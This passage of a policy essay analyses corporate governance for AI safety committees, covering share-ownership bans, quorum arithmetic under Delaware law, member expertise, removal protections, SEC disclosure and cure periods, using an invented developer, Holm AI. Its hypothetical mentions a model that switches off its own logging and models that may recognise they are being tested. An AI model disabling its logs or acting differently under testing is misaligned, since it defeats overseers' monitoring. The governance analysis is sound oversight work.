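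There is a decent argument for letting members own shares: a disaster would hurt the share price, so an owner has some reason to be careful. That reason is strong enough in many ordinary cases, such as a flaw that would embarrass the company. It is too weak when the damage would far exceed the company's value, which is the kind of harm that most worries people about frontier models. A member paid a flat fee may avoid upsetting the board if she needs the income, but her fee doesn't depend on when the model is released.

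The practical objection to banning members from owning shares in the developer is harder to answer. A ban would exclude some good candidates and make others choose between joining the committee and keeping shares worth a great deal of money. Start-ups often pay directors in shares because they are short of cash, and former employees, who understand a developer's models better than most outsiders, may still hold shares they earned years ago. A look-back period of any length would not solve this, because it measures how long ago someone left, not what they still own.

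The committee needs only a few people, and the ban on financial stakes need not apply to the rest of the board. Anthropic already forbids its trustees to have a financial stake and has still recruited a former head of the Federal Reserve. Recusal, in which a member with a conflict sits out a decision, is a poor substitute for a ban. It works when a conflict affects one contract, but a member who owns shares in the developer has a conflict over every release and would have to sit out most of the committee's work.

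The better rule is therefore to bar safety committee members from owning shares or options in the developer, except through diversified funds, and to pay them in cash. Companies that require directors to own stock would have to exempt these members. New members would need a few months to sell their shares, or longer at a private company, where buyers are scarce. Until then, a trustee could hold the shares with instructions to sell them at the first opportunity. The ban should last for a year or two after a member leaves. Otherwise a company could reward her for a convenient vote with shares as soon as she left.

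## How many members should there be, with what expertise, and who may remove them?

A strict independence rule disqualifies more candidates and makes a committee harder to fill, so the rules on size and expertise must be realistic. A reasonable minimum is three members, at least one of whom has worked on the safety of large AI models. The number of seats matters less than it seems, because company law often lets two members decide for a committee of five and a member's independence means little if the chief executive can remove her.

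### Minimum sizes

Delaware allows a board committee to have one member, and California requires at least two. For audit committees, the NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* (2026) requires at least three members, all of them independent, and Nasdaq has the same minimum. A company that has just gone public can start with one member on the day of listing, but must have two within 90 days and three within a year. A law on safety committees could let developers add members on a similar schedule.

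The NYSE exempts controlled companies from having a majority of independent directors and from having independent pay and nominating committees, but it still requires them to have a three-member audit committee. A safety committee rule would therefore bind a founder who holds most of the votes if it copied the audit committee rule, but not if it copied the nominating committee rule with its exemption.

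A committee needs at least three members to reach a decision when they disagree. Anthropic's committee has two, so either member can block a decision that needs the committee's approval.

### Counting the votes

Under the Delaware Code, a committee's quorum (the number of members who must attend) is normally a majority of its serving members. A company can raise the quorum or lower it to as little as a third of serving members. Decisions normally require a majority of those present.

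| Members serving | Normal quorum | Votes that can decide | Lowest quorum allowed | Votes that can then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Under the normal quorum, two votes can be enough to approve a decision on any committee of two to five members. Adding seats can make approval easier because there are more people who might supply those two votes. Suppose three members of a five-member committee oppose a release and two support it. If two of the opponents are absent, the remaining three members form a quorum and approve the release by two votes to one. With the lowest quorum, one member of a full committee of three could approve a release alone.

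Vacancies make this worse because a committee's quorum shrinks with its membership, so the last member of a safety committee could clear a model alone, without first filling the empty seats. The quorum of a full Delaware board instead depends on its total number of seats. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*, the only director left on a board of three had issued himself 25 million shares and awarded himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The court held that he could not validly do either alone. He could have filled the empty seats first, because Delaware law lets the remaining directors do so even when they are too few for a quorum, as *Chancery Court Employs Context Driven Analysis in Adopting Nuanced Interpretations of DGCL Provisions* (2021) explains.

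Delaware law also allows ways around a three-member minimum. Unless the company's rules forbid it, a committee can create a subcommittee of one member and give it all the committee's powers. A company's charter can also give one director more votes than the others, and those extra votes normally count in committees too. If one member of a three-person committee had three votes and the others had one each, she would hold three of the five votes and could form a quorum and decide alone.

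The National Law Review's *Are Alternate Committee Members “Then Serving”?* discusses whether alternates, who stand in for absent members, should be included when calculating a committee's quorum. For a committee with three members and two alternates, a majority quorum is three if alternates are included and two if they aren't. A company should settle this with one sentence in its bylaws.

The best repair is to require a release to win votes equal to a majority of the committee's seats, including empty ones. The rule could also forbid extra votes and one-member subcommittees. A committee of three would always need two votes, and a committee of five would need three. Holm AI, the invented developer whose computer scientist resigned on 12 February, could still release its model on 1 March if both remaining members agreed. If another member left, the release would have to wait until the board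 filled a seat.

This works when the company needs the committee's approval, but works badly when a release goes ahead unless the committee votes to stop it, because each absence then makes the release harder to stop. Delaware law lets a company require more than a majority of those present for a committee decision, but never less, so a rule that any two of five members can stop a release would be legally doubtful. The company can get the same result by requiring four of the five members to approve a release.

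### Expertise rules in finance

The NYSE requires every member of an audit committee to be financially literate, or to become so within a reasonable time after joining, and at least one member to have expertise in accounting or financial management. The company's board decides what counts as financial literacy and as expertise.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines an "audit committee financial expert" in more detail, as someone who understands accounting principles, can judge how a company has applied them, and has experience with accounts about as complex as the company's own. Supervising accountants can count as experience, so a former chief executive may qualify without having prepared accounts. The NYSE doesn't require a company to have such an expert, but a board may presume that anyone who fits the SEC's definition has the expertise the exchange does require.

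A banking rule is closer to AI safety because it concerns risk. The Federal Reserve's *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) applies to companies that own banks and have at least $50 billion in assets. The risk committee must have a written charter, meet at least quarterly and report directly to the board. At least one member must have experience "identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures" at large, complex financial firms. The chair must be independent, which rules out anyone who has worked for the company in the last three years and close relatives of its recent executives. The rule sets no minimum number of members. The Federal Reserve (2023) applies the same membership requirements to holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets.

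Two parts of this rule would suit AI developers well. First, the committee may not take on other work, which would stop a developer from adding AI safety to its audit committee's agenda. Second, a company whose shares don't trade on an exchange must satisfy the Federal Reserve that the committee's chair would count as independent under an exchange's standards. A regulator could likewise apply those standards, or stricter ones, to a private developer such as OpenAI.

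The weak part of the rule is that only the chair must be independent. When the Federal Reserve (2014) adopted it, some commenters argued that managers improve a committee's discussions, while two others wanted more independent directors. The Federal Reserve let each company decide the proportion, but made clear that a bank's risk committee oversees policies and not day-to-day practice. A safety committee, by contrast, may have to vote on a particular model a few days before its release, and four executives could then outvote an independent chair. Managers can share what they know by attending the meeting without a vote.

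### What would an AI expert be?

A safety committee could use the same two levels of expertise. Every member would need to be able to read a report on a model's tests and ask sensible questions about it, such as whether the model could have recognised that it was being tested. New members could learn this in a few months. At least one member would need direct experience of designing, running or reviewing safety tests of large AI models, or of managing the people who did.

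It makes sense to define an expert by her experience. The Federal Reserve first proposed a test that included a general understanding of risk management, then switched to experience. When it made the same change for chief risk officers, it explained that experience gave companies and supervisors a more reliable and objective way to judge fitness. Requiring, say, ten years of work on model safety would also make it harder for a developer's board to call someone an AI expert just because she is clever.

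Under this definition, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano would qualify at OpenAI. Holm's computer scientist would qualify only if she had worked on the safety of large models; a career in databases would not be enough. The retired cyber-defence official on the same committee might understand well how a model could break into a power company's network but be unable to tell whether the engineers had tested for it properly.

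### Are there enough of them?

Few people understand frontier models, and most of those who do have worked for a developer, own shares in one or receive research funding from one. An independence rule excludes many of them, so a company could reasonably argue that its committee cannot be both independent and expert.

The shortage is worse than in accounting, because one accountant can serve several companies. The NYSE asks a board to check that a member has enough time only if she sits on more than three listed companies' audit committees. An AI expert could hardly sit on the safety committees of both Anthropic and OpenAI, because they compete and she would learn each one's plans.

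Independence also conflicts with up-to-date knowledge. If former employees have to wait three years, a researcher who left a developer in early 2024 could join its committee in early 2027, when the models she knew best would be long out of date. She could keep up by working for a university, a government institute or an outside evaluator, as long as the developer wasn't paying her employer large fees. Christiano did something like this after leaving OpenAI in 2021.

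The objection grows more serious as the rule demands more experts. The six companies that signed the White House Accord would need six experts in total if each committee had one, which looks achievable, and eighteen if each had three, which looks hard. OpenAI already has two. Fan and Nguyen's proposal for three experts at every AI start-up seems unrealistic.

Before 2014, banks made a similar complaint to the Federal Reserve, saying that its definition of expertise would leave too few candidates. The Federal Reserve kept the requirement but no longer asked for direct experience in every area on its list, and it let smaller banks choose someone who had managed risk in another industry. It expected the other members to understand the basics, and riskier banks to have more members with deeper knowledge. It did not require training because it did not think the benefit would justify the burden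 on so many companies.

A definition can be too loose, though. *What's a Risk Expert?*, an article in the trade magazine Bank Director, found years later that few large banks had directors with a specialist's skills in risk management. Most of those banks were presumably complying with the rule, which suggests that many people can count as having "experience" because they once ran a large organization.

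### Advisers and mixed committees

A committee can hire experts who have the knowledge its members lack. The NYSE's rules for pay committees show how to keep such experts somewhat independent of management. A pay committee can choose its own consultants and lawyers, and it oversees their work at the company's expense. Before choosing an adviser, the committee must consider how much of the revenue of the adviser's employer comes from the company and whether the adviser owns the company's shares, but it may still choose someone with such ties.

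A safety committee with these powers could pay an outside evaluator to repeat the developer's most important tests. For Holm, the evaluator could check whether the model still switches off its logging after the engineers' repair. But advisers have no vote, and members with no technical background may not know what to ask them or how to judge between two who disagree. The committee would therefore still need its one expert member even if it hired advisers.

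Another answer is to combine different skills. An opinion article published by GARP (2024), a professional association for risk managers, recommends that a bank's risk committee have at least one specialist in each of four areas, including credit and technology, and fill the other seats with people with relevant business experience. A safety committee could likewise include someone who has tested AI models, a specialist in cybersecurity or biology, and someone who has run a dangerous operation, such as a chemical plant or a hospital. The last may know little about AI but a lot about how people in an organisation under pressure persuade themselves to take a risk.

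The same article proposes barring former regulators from bank boards to prevent conflicts of interest. Copying that ban for AI would be a mistake, at least for now, because government institutes are among the few places where people can test frontier models without working for a developer. A waiting period after leaving government would address most of these conflicts.

Holm's original committee was a fairly good mix, but only one member understood models, and the committee lost that knowledge when she left. A developer that releases models often should therefore have five members, two of them experts on models. This costs little more, and the committee can still question the engineers if either expert leaves.

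### Who appoints the members?

The full board normally chooses its committees, sometimes with the votes of only a minority of directors. A board with seven seats has a quorum when four directors attend, and three of those four can decide. In Delaware, a company incorporated since July 1996 can create a committee by such a vote. Older companies need a majority of the whole board unless they have opted into the newer rule. The California Corporations Code requires a majority of the authorised number of directors to appoint a committee's members, which is four on a seven-seat board. *The Case of the Insufficient Majority* uses a board of this size to show that three directors can take many decisions in California but cannot set up a committee.

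Holm's chief executive and two allies could therefore choose the safety committee at a poorly attended meeting. California's rule would help a little by requiring them to get one more vote.

A safety rule could let a company's independent nominating committee choose the safety committee's members, so that the chief executive doesn't choose them directly. The NYSE requires most listed companies to have a nominating committee, made up entirely of independent directors, to pick or recommend candidates for the board. Many of the companies that most need this protection lack it, since controlled companies are exempt and private ones aren't covered. A nominating committee may also know little about AI and end up asking the chief executive for names.

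A trust or charity outside the company can appoint directors, as happens at Anthropic. In Delaware, the charter can let the holders of one class of shares elect particular directors, and the trust then holds that class. The NYSE doesn't require such directors to go through the nominating committee. But the right to elect directors doesn't include the right to put them on a particular committee, so the charter would have to reserve all or most of the safety committee's seats for the directors the trust elects.

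### Who can remove them?

A board can usually remove a director from a committee by the same ordinary vote that appointed her. She stays on the board but loses her say over releases. If Holm's hospital executive objected to the model on 25 February, three of the four directors at a meeting could replace her before the release on 1 March.

Normally, only shareholders can remove a committee member from the board altogether. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can do this without giving a reason. A chief executive who holds that majority can remove her himself, and one who doesn't can ask the other shareholders to do it. *Perlegos v. Atmel Corporation* describes a chairman who learned that his board was about to remove him. Before the board could meet, he called a shareholders' meeting to remove the directors who served on a special committee. The next day the board elected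 a new chairman, who cancelled the shareholders' meeting. The officers the board had ousted sued to get their jobs back and have the meeting held.

A chief executive seldom needs to go that far. A member who wants to keep her seat knows which votes would endanger it, so she may save her objections for the worst cases or put them mildly. If she does object and loses her seat, the chief executive could keep replacing members until he had three outsiders who agreed with him. The committee would still be fully independent on paper, because none of them would have shares, contracts or an old friendship with him.

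A company's bylaws can make it harder to remove a committee member by requiring a supermajority of the board. Holm's bylaws could require two-thirds of all seven directors, or five votes, to change the safety committee's membership. The chief executive and two allies would then need two more votes. However, many boards can amend their own bylaws, and Holm's board could delete the requirement by an ordinary majority and then remove the member. The rule should therefore go in the charter, which the board can't amend without shareholder approval. The US government's 2019 settlement with Facebook used a supermajority rule to protect the members of the company's privacy committee.

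Delaware's statute lets a simple majority of shareholder votes remove directors, so a bylaw requiring two-thirds would probably conflict with it. This threshold should therefore also go in the charter. It would stop a founder with 60% of the votes from removing directors alone, but not one with 70%.

Delaware law offers two stronger protections against a founder like that. If a trust's class of shares elects a director, only the holders of that class can remove her without cause. A company can also divide its directors into up to three groups, with one group standing for election each year. Shareholders can then remove a director only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise, so a new member could be protected from removal without cause for up to three years. But neither protection stops the board from removing her from the committee, and a company that adopts either one also needs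 the supermajority rule.

Members should be removable, because some will miss meetings, leak secrets or do the job badly, and keeping them would weaken the committee. Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing an ethics board member require a serious reason and more than a simple majority, and this rule suits a safety committee too. The charter could list the acceptable reasons, exclude disagreement over a release from them, and leave the decision to the independent directors. It could also delay any removal until the committee has voted on the model under review, so that the hospital executive would still have her vote on 1 March.

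## What should a company have to disclose about its committee?

A charter that protects safety committee members from removal does little good if nobody outside the company learns when the board removes one. Listed companies in the US must already publish much about their audit, pay and nominating committees, but the rules do not mention safety committees. A developer could publish most of the missing information, including the members' names and the board's reasons for considering them independent, without much harm. Test results and arguments between members are harder to publish, and it may be better to send some of it to a regulator in confidence.

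### What listed companies publish each year

The main rule is Item 407 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must tell investors apart from their accounts. eCFR's *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance* requires a company to name each director it considers independent and describe any ties the board considered in deciding this that it has not already disclosed as dealings with insiders. The company only has to describe these ties "by specific category or type", so a reader may learn that a director's employer sells computing power to the company, but not how much. A controlled company that relies on an exemption from the independence rules, as Anthropic does, must identify the exemption and explain why it qualifies.

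The company must also say whether it has audit, pay and nominating committees, who sits on them, how often each met in the past year, and whether each has a charter that shareholders can read on the company's website. For most new board candidates, it must say who recommended them, for example a shareholder, the chief executive or a search firm. The company normally puts this information in the proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before the annual meeting. It is due within 120 days of the end of the financial year.

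Item 407 requires every company to describe its board's role in overseeing risk. A developer with a safety committee would probably mention it there, but one sentence might satisfy the requirement.

Under the attendance rule, a company must name any director who attended fewer than 75% of the meetings of the board and her committees, taken together. Readers might therefore not learn that a director missed every safety committee meeting. If she attended all sixteen board and audit committee meetings in a year but none of the four safety committee meetings, her attendance rate would be 80%, and the company would not have to name her.

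### Events that need a faster report

Between annual filings, companies report important events on Form 8-K, normally within four business days, according to Dykema's *Current Reports on Form 8-K* (2013). Item 5.02 covers directors who leave. After an ordinary resignation, the company has to report only the resignation and its date, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC Staff Comments on Director Resignation Form 8-K Timeliness*. If the director left over a disagreement, the company must also list the committees she sat on, describe the circumstances and file any letter she wrote about leaving, according to *Disclosure Obligations for Director*.

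SEC staff read "disagreement" broadly. The term includes a dispute over how a chairman and board dealt with a director suspected of leaking information, according to guidance reproduced in PwC's *Section 217 Item 5.02*, which cites a 2007 case against Hewlett-Packard. So a resignation over how a board handled an evaluator's warning about a model should count too.

Holm AI, the invented developer, is private, so none of this applies to it. If it were listed, it would have to report the computer scientist's resignation of Friday 12 February by 19 February, ten days before the release, since the Monday in between is a public holiday. Holm would also have to disclose the dispute if she had left over the logging problem. If she had left for a new job, Holm would not have to mention the safety committee in its report, and readers might not realise that the committee had lost its only expert on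 models.

A board can also remove a critic without filing a Form 8-K. PwC's *Section 117 Item 5.02* explains that a company doesn't have to file one when it decides not to renominate a director, unless she responds by resigning or refusing to stand for re-election. Item 5.02 also doesn't cover a director who loses her committee seat but stays on the board.

Item 3.01 covers notices that a company has failed to meet an exchange's listing rules, according to Weil's *Form 8-K Triggering Events* (2025). The four-day deadline also applies to this item. An audit committee that fell to two members could lead to such a notice, but a safety committee of two would not, because no exchange requires a larger one. If an exchange set a minimum size for safety committees, Item 3.01 would cover breaches without any change to the form.

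### The SEC committee's recommendation

On 4 December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies disclose more about AI. The draft it considered would require them to disclose "board oversight mechanisms, if any, for overseeing the deployment of AI" (quoted in Ervine, 2025, *SEC Investor Advisory Committee*). Companies would also have to define what they mean by AI and report any effects on their operations and customers that are material, meaning important to investors.

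The words "if any" could let a company without oversight disclose nothing, though Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a duty to disclose *whether* the board or a committee is responsible, which would require such a company to say that neither is. The word "deployment" is a bigger problem for safety committees because it does not clearly cover a developer's tests of a dangerous model during training. The Investor Advisory Committee had in mind companies that use AI, such as airlines that set prices with it.

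The committee complained that current disclosures were "uneven and inconsistent". It cited figures showing that 60% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US listed companies, regarded AI as a material risk, while 40% made disclosures about AI and 15% disclosed something about how their boards oversaw it. So at least three-quarters of the companies that saw a material risk disclosed nothing about how their boards oversaw it.

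These figures are rough. Crowell & Moring repeat them from a source that the committee cited, but don't name the source or give the year. More companies saw a material risk than made any disclosure about AI, which is odd because a company usually reveals such a view by disclosing it. The percentages may therefore come from different documents or years. Bloomberg Law's *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025) reports that the draft drew partly on a 2024 report by Deloitte and the USC Marshall School of Business. The 15% is reasonable evidence that few companies volunteered this information before the White House Accord, but it is a poor guide to what they publish now.

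Fourteen members voted for the recommendation, two voted against it and two abstained, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). The minutes do not name the dissenters. Ervine reports that one member, John Gulliver, was concerned that the recommendation would add to companies' disclosure duties just as the SEC was trying to reduce them.

The SEC's commissioners were divided. Caroline Crenshaw called the recommendation "very helpful" in *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee* (Crenshaw, 2025), but by the end of that month the SEC was due to have no Democratic appointees left. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, argued in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (Atkins, 2025) that existing rules already make companies disclose whatever is material about AI, and that the SEC should not write a new requirement for every new development.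 This argument is fair when applied to AI's effect on profits, but it works less well for a safety committee, because a weak committee may endanger people outside the company long before it affects the share price.

The SEC has since moved further from the recommendation. It is reviewing Regulation S-K line by line to remove requirements it considers immaterial, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), and Atkins wants to leave corporate governance standards to the states. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the federal rule that lets shareholders add proposals to a company's proxy statement. Shareholders who wanted a developer to publish its safety committee's charter would lose an obvious way to ask for it. Another proposal would give newly listed companies at least five years of lighter disclosure duties, which could benefit Anthropic and SpaceX.

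None of these proposals is final, and some do not concern board oversight. The SEC's proposal of 13 November, for example, covers executives' and directors' pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). Some outsiders still want the SEC to act on the advisory committee's work. In May 2026 the company Indemnify AI (2026) wrote to support the complaint about uneven disclosure, though it asked the SEC to focus on getting dollar estimates from managers.

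The SEC can still punish false statements. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said on 30 October 2026 that it would act where companies' disclosures about AI fell short, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026). The article is mainly about spending on AI, but a listed developer that falsely told investors it had an independent safety committee would run a similar risk. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) suggests that companies treat the advisory committee's recommendations as good practice even if the SEC never adopts them.

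### What a safety committee could disclose

A rule for safety committees could borrow from Item 407 and Form 8-K, but it would need to add disclosures that neither requires. It would bind private developers such as OpenAI only through a separate law or contract.

| Disclosure | When | What an outsider could check | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' names, and who proposed them | Within four business days of any change | Whether the committee has enough members and an expert, and whether the chief executive picked them | Very little, though members may attract lobbying or abuse |
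| Reasons for finding each member independent | On appointment, then yearly | Whether the board overlooked a tie or excused a large one | Members' finances and friendships; the price of a supply contract |
| Recusals | Yearly | Whether members with known conflicts sat out, and who was left to decide | An unannounced deal with a member's employer |
| Dates of meetings, and attendance | Yearly | Whether the committee met before each release | Plans for an unannounced model, if the dates come out too soon |
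| Releases reviewed, and the decision on each | On the day of release | Whether a model skipped review | A weakness that attackers could exploit, if the company gives details |
| Decisions the board overruled | Before the release goes ahead | Whether the committee's objections have any effect | The safety problem itself; evidence for lawsuits |

The first item should cover changes to the committee as well as to the board, which would close the gap in Item 5.02. The reasons for independence should include rough figures. In the earlier example of the cloud company executive, the developer could say that it provides between 5% and 10% of her employer's revenue. An outsider could compare that share with the limit in the rule without learning the contract price.

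The dates of a committee's meetings matter more than the number, because a committee that met four times in a year might have held every meeting after the year's only release. For each model, the company could publish when the committee received the final test results and when it made its decision. If both happened on the same day, members probably had little time to read the results.

Audit committees already publish a short report that could serve as a model. Under Item 407, they must state whether they discussed the accounts with managers and the outside auditors, received the auditors' letter about their independence, and recommended including the accounts in the annual report. The members' names appear underneath. At each release, a safety committee could publish a similar report, with its members' names, stating that it discussed the tests with the engineers and the outside evaluators,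 that the evaluators disclosed their ties to the developer, and that it approved the release. The report would reveal no technical details, but members might hesitate to put their names to it if they had not discussed the tests.

Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to withhold most of the list. A competitor gains almost nothing from knowing that three named directors met on 20 February. Security is a better reason to withhold details of the committee's decisions, because an attacker who read "approved on condition that engineers fix the logging" would learn that the logging was weak. The company could disclose that the committee had set a condition, then describe the condition once the engineers had met it.

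### Would members stop recording their objections?

If every disagreement became public, a member might raise her doubts with the chair by telephone and then vote with the others. The public record would show no disagreement, and the members would lose a written account of their concerns. The 8-K rule already creates a similar temptation. It requires a company to disclose a disagreement only when a director leaves because of it, so a company and a departing director who want to avoid publicity may both prefer to give another reason for the departure.

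But directors have good reasons to put objections in writing. Delaware law lets a director escape liability for an unlawful dividend by having her dissent entered in the minutes. In the Blue Bell case, the lack of any record that the board had discussed food safety helped the shareholder who sued. A safety committee member who expects a disaster would want proof that she opposed the release, so publicity probably would not end written dissent. But it might well discourage more tentative doubts, which are often the ones a committee most needs to discuss.

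One compromise is to publish the votes without names, as the SEC's minutes do. Leaving out names protects two dissenters among eighteen voters much better than one among three, especially if only one of the three understands the models. A small committee could instead publish how many of its decisions each year were not unanimous and how many releases it delayed or changed.

The full record, with names and reasons, could go to a regulator in confidence. Bank examiners routinely read the minutes of boards and their committees, and the government examiners ARI proposes could do the same at AI developers. California already has a limited channel of this kind. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, but these summaries don't cover directors' votes.

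Confidential reports to the regulator would largely address the worry about competitors, attackers and newspapers. They would do less for a committee member who fears the chief executive, because the chief executive's staff would probably prepare them. That member should be able to send her objection to the regulator herself. Company lawyers might still water down the minutes if the regulator could use them in a prosecution. A law could bar the use of a member's recorded doubts against her personally, but extending that protection to the company would make the reports much less useful.

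Secrecy would also prevent the public from knowing whether the regulator had read the reports or acted on them. A company should therefore have to disclose any decision to overrule the committee, even if the reasons stay confidential. Suppose Holm's hospital executive votes against the release on 25 February. With only two members left, the committee cannot approve it. If the full board decides to go ahead anyway, Holm would have to announce before 1 March that it had overruled its safety committee. The executive's account of how the model switched off its logs would go only to the regulator.

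## How long should a company have to repair a committee that breaks the rules?

Holm AI, the invented developer, has two members left on a safety committee that should have three, and no rule yet sets a deadline for finding another. Nasdaq gives a listed company at least 180 days to fill one empty seat on its audit committee. That is a reasonable time to look for a good director, but far too long for a developer to keep releasing models with a committee member missing. A safety rule should therefore set a deadline for filling the seat and limit what the company may release in the meantime.

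### How long audit committees get

SEC Rule 10A-3 requires stock exchanges to give a company a chance to repair its audit committee before they delist it (remove its shares from trading). The rule leaves most of the procedure to the exchanges. But if a member stops being independent "for reasons outside the member's reasonable control", an exchange may let that member stay only until the next annual shareholders' meeting or for one year, whichever comes first.

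Suppose a member's husband accepts a small consulting contract with the company without asking her. The SEC's test counts his fee as hers, so she is no longer independent. She can keep her seat for a while, but the company must notify the exchange and tell shareholders whether keeping her on harms the committee's ability to act independently. She would not have the right to stay if she had accepted the contract herself.

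Rule 10A-3 has no deadline for filling an empty seat because it sets no minimum committee size. The exchanges set the minimum of three. Under Nasdaq's Rule 5605(c)(4), a company with one vacancy has until its next annual meeting or one year from the departure to fill it, whichever comes first. If the meeting falls less than 180 days after the departure, the company has 180 days from the departure instead. Nasdaq's enforcement rules, *Failure to Meet Listing Standards*, contain the same periods.

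The 180-day minimum dates from 2006. Before then, the period ended at the next annual meeting or after a year, whichever came first, as Cooley's *SEC approves change in Nasdaq cure period for insufficient independent directors* explains. A company whose committee member left a week before the meeting had a week to find a replacement. The SEC (2006) received two comment letters on the change, both in support.

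The NYSE adopted the SEC's provision on lost independence but sets no deadline for filling an empty seat. NYSE-listed companies must report any change in a required committee within five business days, and the chief executive must give prompt written notice of any breach, according to Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026). The exchange can then reprimand the company, suspend trading in its shares or delist it.

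### A departure on 1 March

Suppose a company has three members on its audit committee and one of them leaves on 1 March 2027. Its annual meeting is on 10 June, 101 days later. Since that is less than 180 days, Nasdaq's alternative applies and the deadline is 28 August. If the meeting were on 10 September, the deadline would be 10 September. If the company had held its meeting in February and the next one were not until March 2028, it would have the full year.

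The table shows how the deadline changes with the fault.

| Fault on 1 March 2027 | Nasdaq | NYSE |
|---|---|---|
| One member leaves | 28 August | No fixed date |
| One member loses her independence for reasons outside her control | 10 June | 10 June |
| One member gives up her independence by choice | Plan due 45 days after Nasdaq's notice; up to 180 days from the notice if staff agree | No fixed date |
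| Two members leave | Same as above | No fixed date |

A member who loses her independence has to leave sooner than the company has to fill an empty seat, which makes sense because she can still vote. But the company might gain time by having her resign on 9 June, since that would create a vacancy and 180 days from then would end on 6 December. Nasdaq could reply that the fault began on 1 March. Under its rule, a company can't use the vacancy period if it is already using a cure period for *another* member, but that doesn't clearly cover this case.

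Nasdaq's vacancy period also doesn't depend on why the seat is empty. A company whose chief executive persuaded the board to remove a critic from the committee would get the same 180 days as one whose committee member had died. A safety rule should deny the period to a company that created the vacancy itself, unless it removed the member for misconduct.

### What happens after the deadline

If the seat is still empty on 28 August, Nasdaq staff must immediately issue a decision to delist the company. The company then has seven days to request a hearing, which costs $20,000. The request normally keeps its shares trading until a panel decides. Nasdaq tries to hold hearings within 45 days of the request, so the committee could still have two members in the second half of October, and the panel could then grant the company an exception.

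Nasdaq can issue a public reprimand for some breaches instead of delisting the company. It considers whether the breach was inadvertent, whether the company has repaired it and whether there is a pattern of violations. A reprimand is not enough on either exchange if the company has broken Rule 10A-3. But the exchanges set the three-member minimum, not that rule, so a company with two independent members on its committee could probably receive only a reprimand.

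Delisting is a poorly targeted penalty for an empty committee seat, because it mostly hurts shareholders, who may have had nothing to do with the vacancy. An exchange will also be reluctant to delist a large company, and the company knows this.

### Time for newly listed companies

A newly listed company can phase in both the size and the independence of its audit committee. One member must be independent on the day of listing, a majority within 90 days of the date the company's registration statement takes effect, and all of them within a year of that date.

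The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (2024) stops Nasdaq companies from adding a cure period to the end of the year allowed for completing a committee. A company that never completed its committee gets no more time, but one that completed it and then lost a member before the year ended can still use the cure period. This distinction is worth copying because it separates companies that had bad luck from companies that did nothing.

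Such stages can become too long. In August 2026 the NYSE proposed giving newly listed companies five years, instead of one, to set up an internal audit function, according to *IPOs* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net. The internal team in the White House Accord is the safety equivalent of that function. A safety committee that waited five years for such a team would have to rely on managers for most of its information during that time.

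### Is 180 days too long for AI?

A developer that released a major model every seven weeks would release three between 1 March and 28 August, and could release a fourth before its delisting hearing. The two remaining committee members might review all four, but their reviews would be of little use if the member who left was the only one who understood models.

A company can also correct its accounts if its audit committee misses something, but a developer can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

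There are still good reasons to allow a generous period. Directors die, fall ill and change jobs, and a company can't prevent this. Without a repair period, a single member could put the company in breach by resigning, which would give her a great deal of power over her colleagues. A rushed search also tends to produce a friend of the chief executive, because friends are the quickest to find. A company that faces an immediate penalty for a conflict of interest also has a reason to keep quiet about it.

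The main objection is that a company loses nothing by waiting until the last day. A board that finds its safety committee inconvenient could interview candidates slowly, release models in the meantime, and still comply by filling the seat on day 179.

The main argument for a long repair period is that finding the right person takes time, while the main concern is what the company does during the search. A rule can therefore allow plenty of time to search but strictly limit releases in the meantime, which makes the length of the period much less important.

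### Rights to cure in AI laws

In legislation, a right to cure usually lets a company avoid a penalty by repairing a violation in time. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* includes a 30-day right to cure, but its one line on the subject doesn't specify when the 30 days begin. If they begin with a notice from the attorney general, a company could violate its safety framework for months before the 30 days started.

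It is also unclear what would count as a cure. If Holm released a model with two approvals after promising three in its framework, appointing a third director a week later would repair the committee, but the model would already be out without the promised review. A real cure would require the full committee to review the model and withdraw it if the members did not approve.

Enacted laws differ on whether a company gets time to fix a violation before it can be penalized. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, gives none, so a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty at once, although the attorney general can choose not to seek one. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also from 2025, gives a company 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general's notice. The company must document how it fixed the violation and make any policy changes needed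 to prevent another. The Texas law is mainly about harmful uses of AI and doesn't regulate boards, but the duty to prevent a repeat would be useful for committees too.

A right to cure makes more sense for paperwork faults than for unapproved model releases. If a company forgets to publish its committee's charter, publishing it two weeks late does nearly as much good as publishing it on time. A law could allow thirty days to fix faults like this and no cure period for releasing a model without the required approval.

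### What should happen while a seat is empty?

A shorter deadline, the simplest fix, does little after a sudden resignation. Holm's computer scientist left on 12 February, and the release is due on 1 March. Even a two-week deadline would end on 26 February, and few companies could find, check and brief a scientist by then. If Holm were delaying on purpose, a short deadline would limit each delay, but another seat could become vacant as soon as the first was filled. The rule could prevent this by capping the total time a committee spends below full strength, for example at 90 days in any twelve months.

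A regulator could also decide case by case whether to allow more time. The NYSE's rule on recovering pay that executives received in error lets the exchange, at its sole discretion, give a company six months to comply and then another six (SEC, 2023). A regulator with a similar power over safety committees could refuse more time to a company that had not interviewed any candidates.

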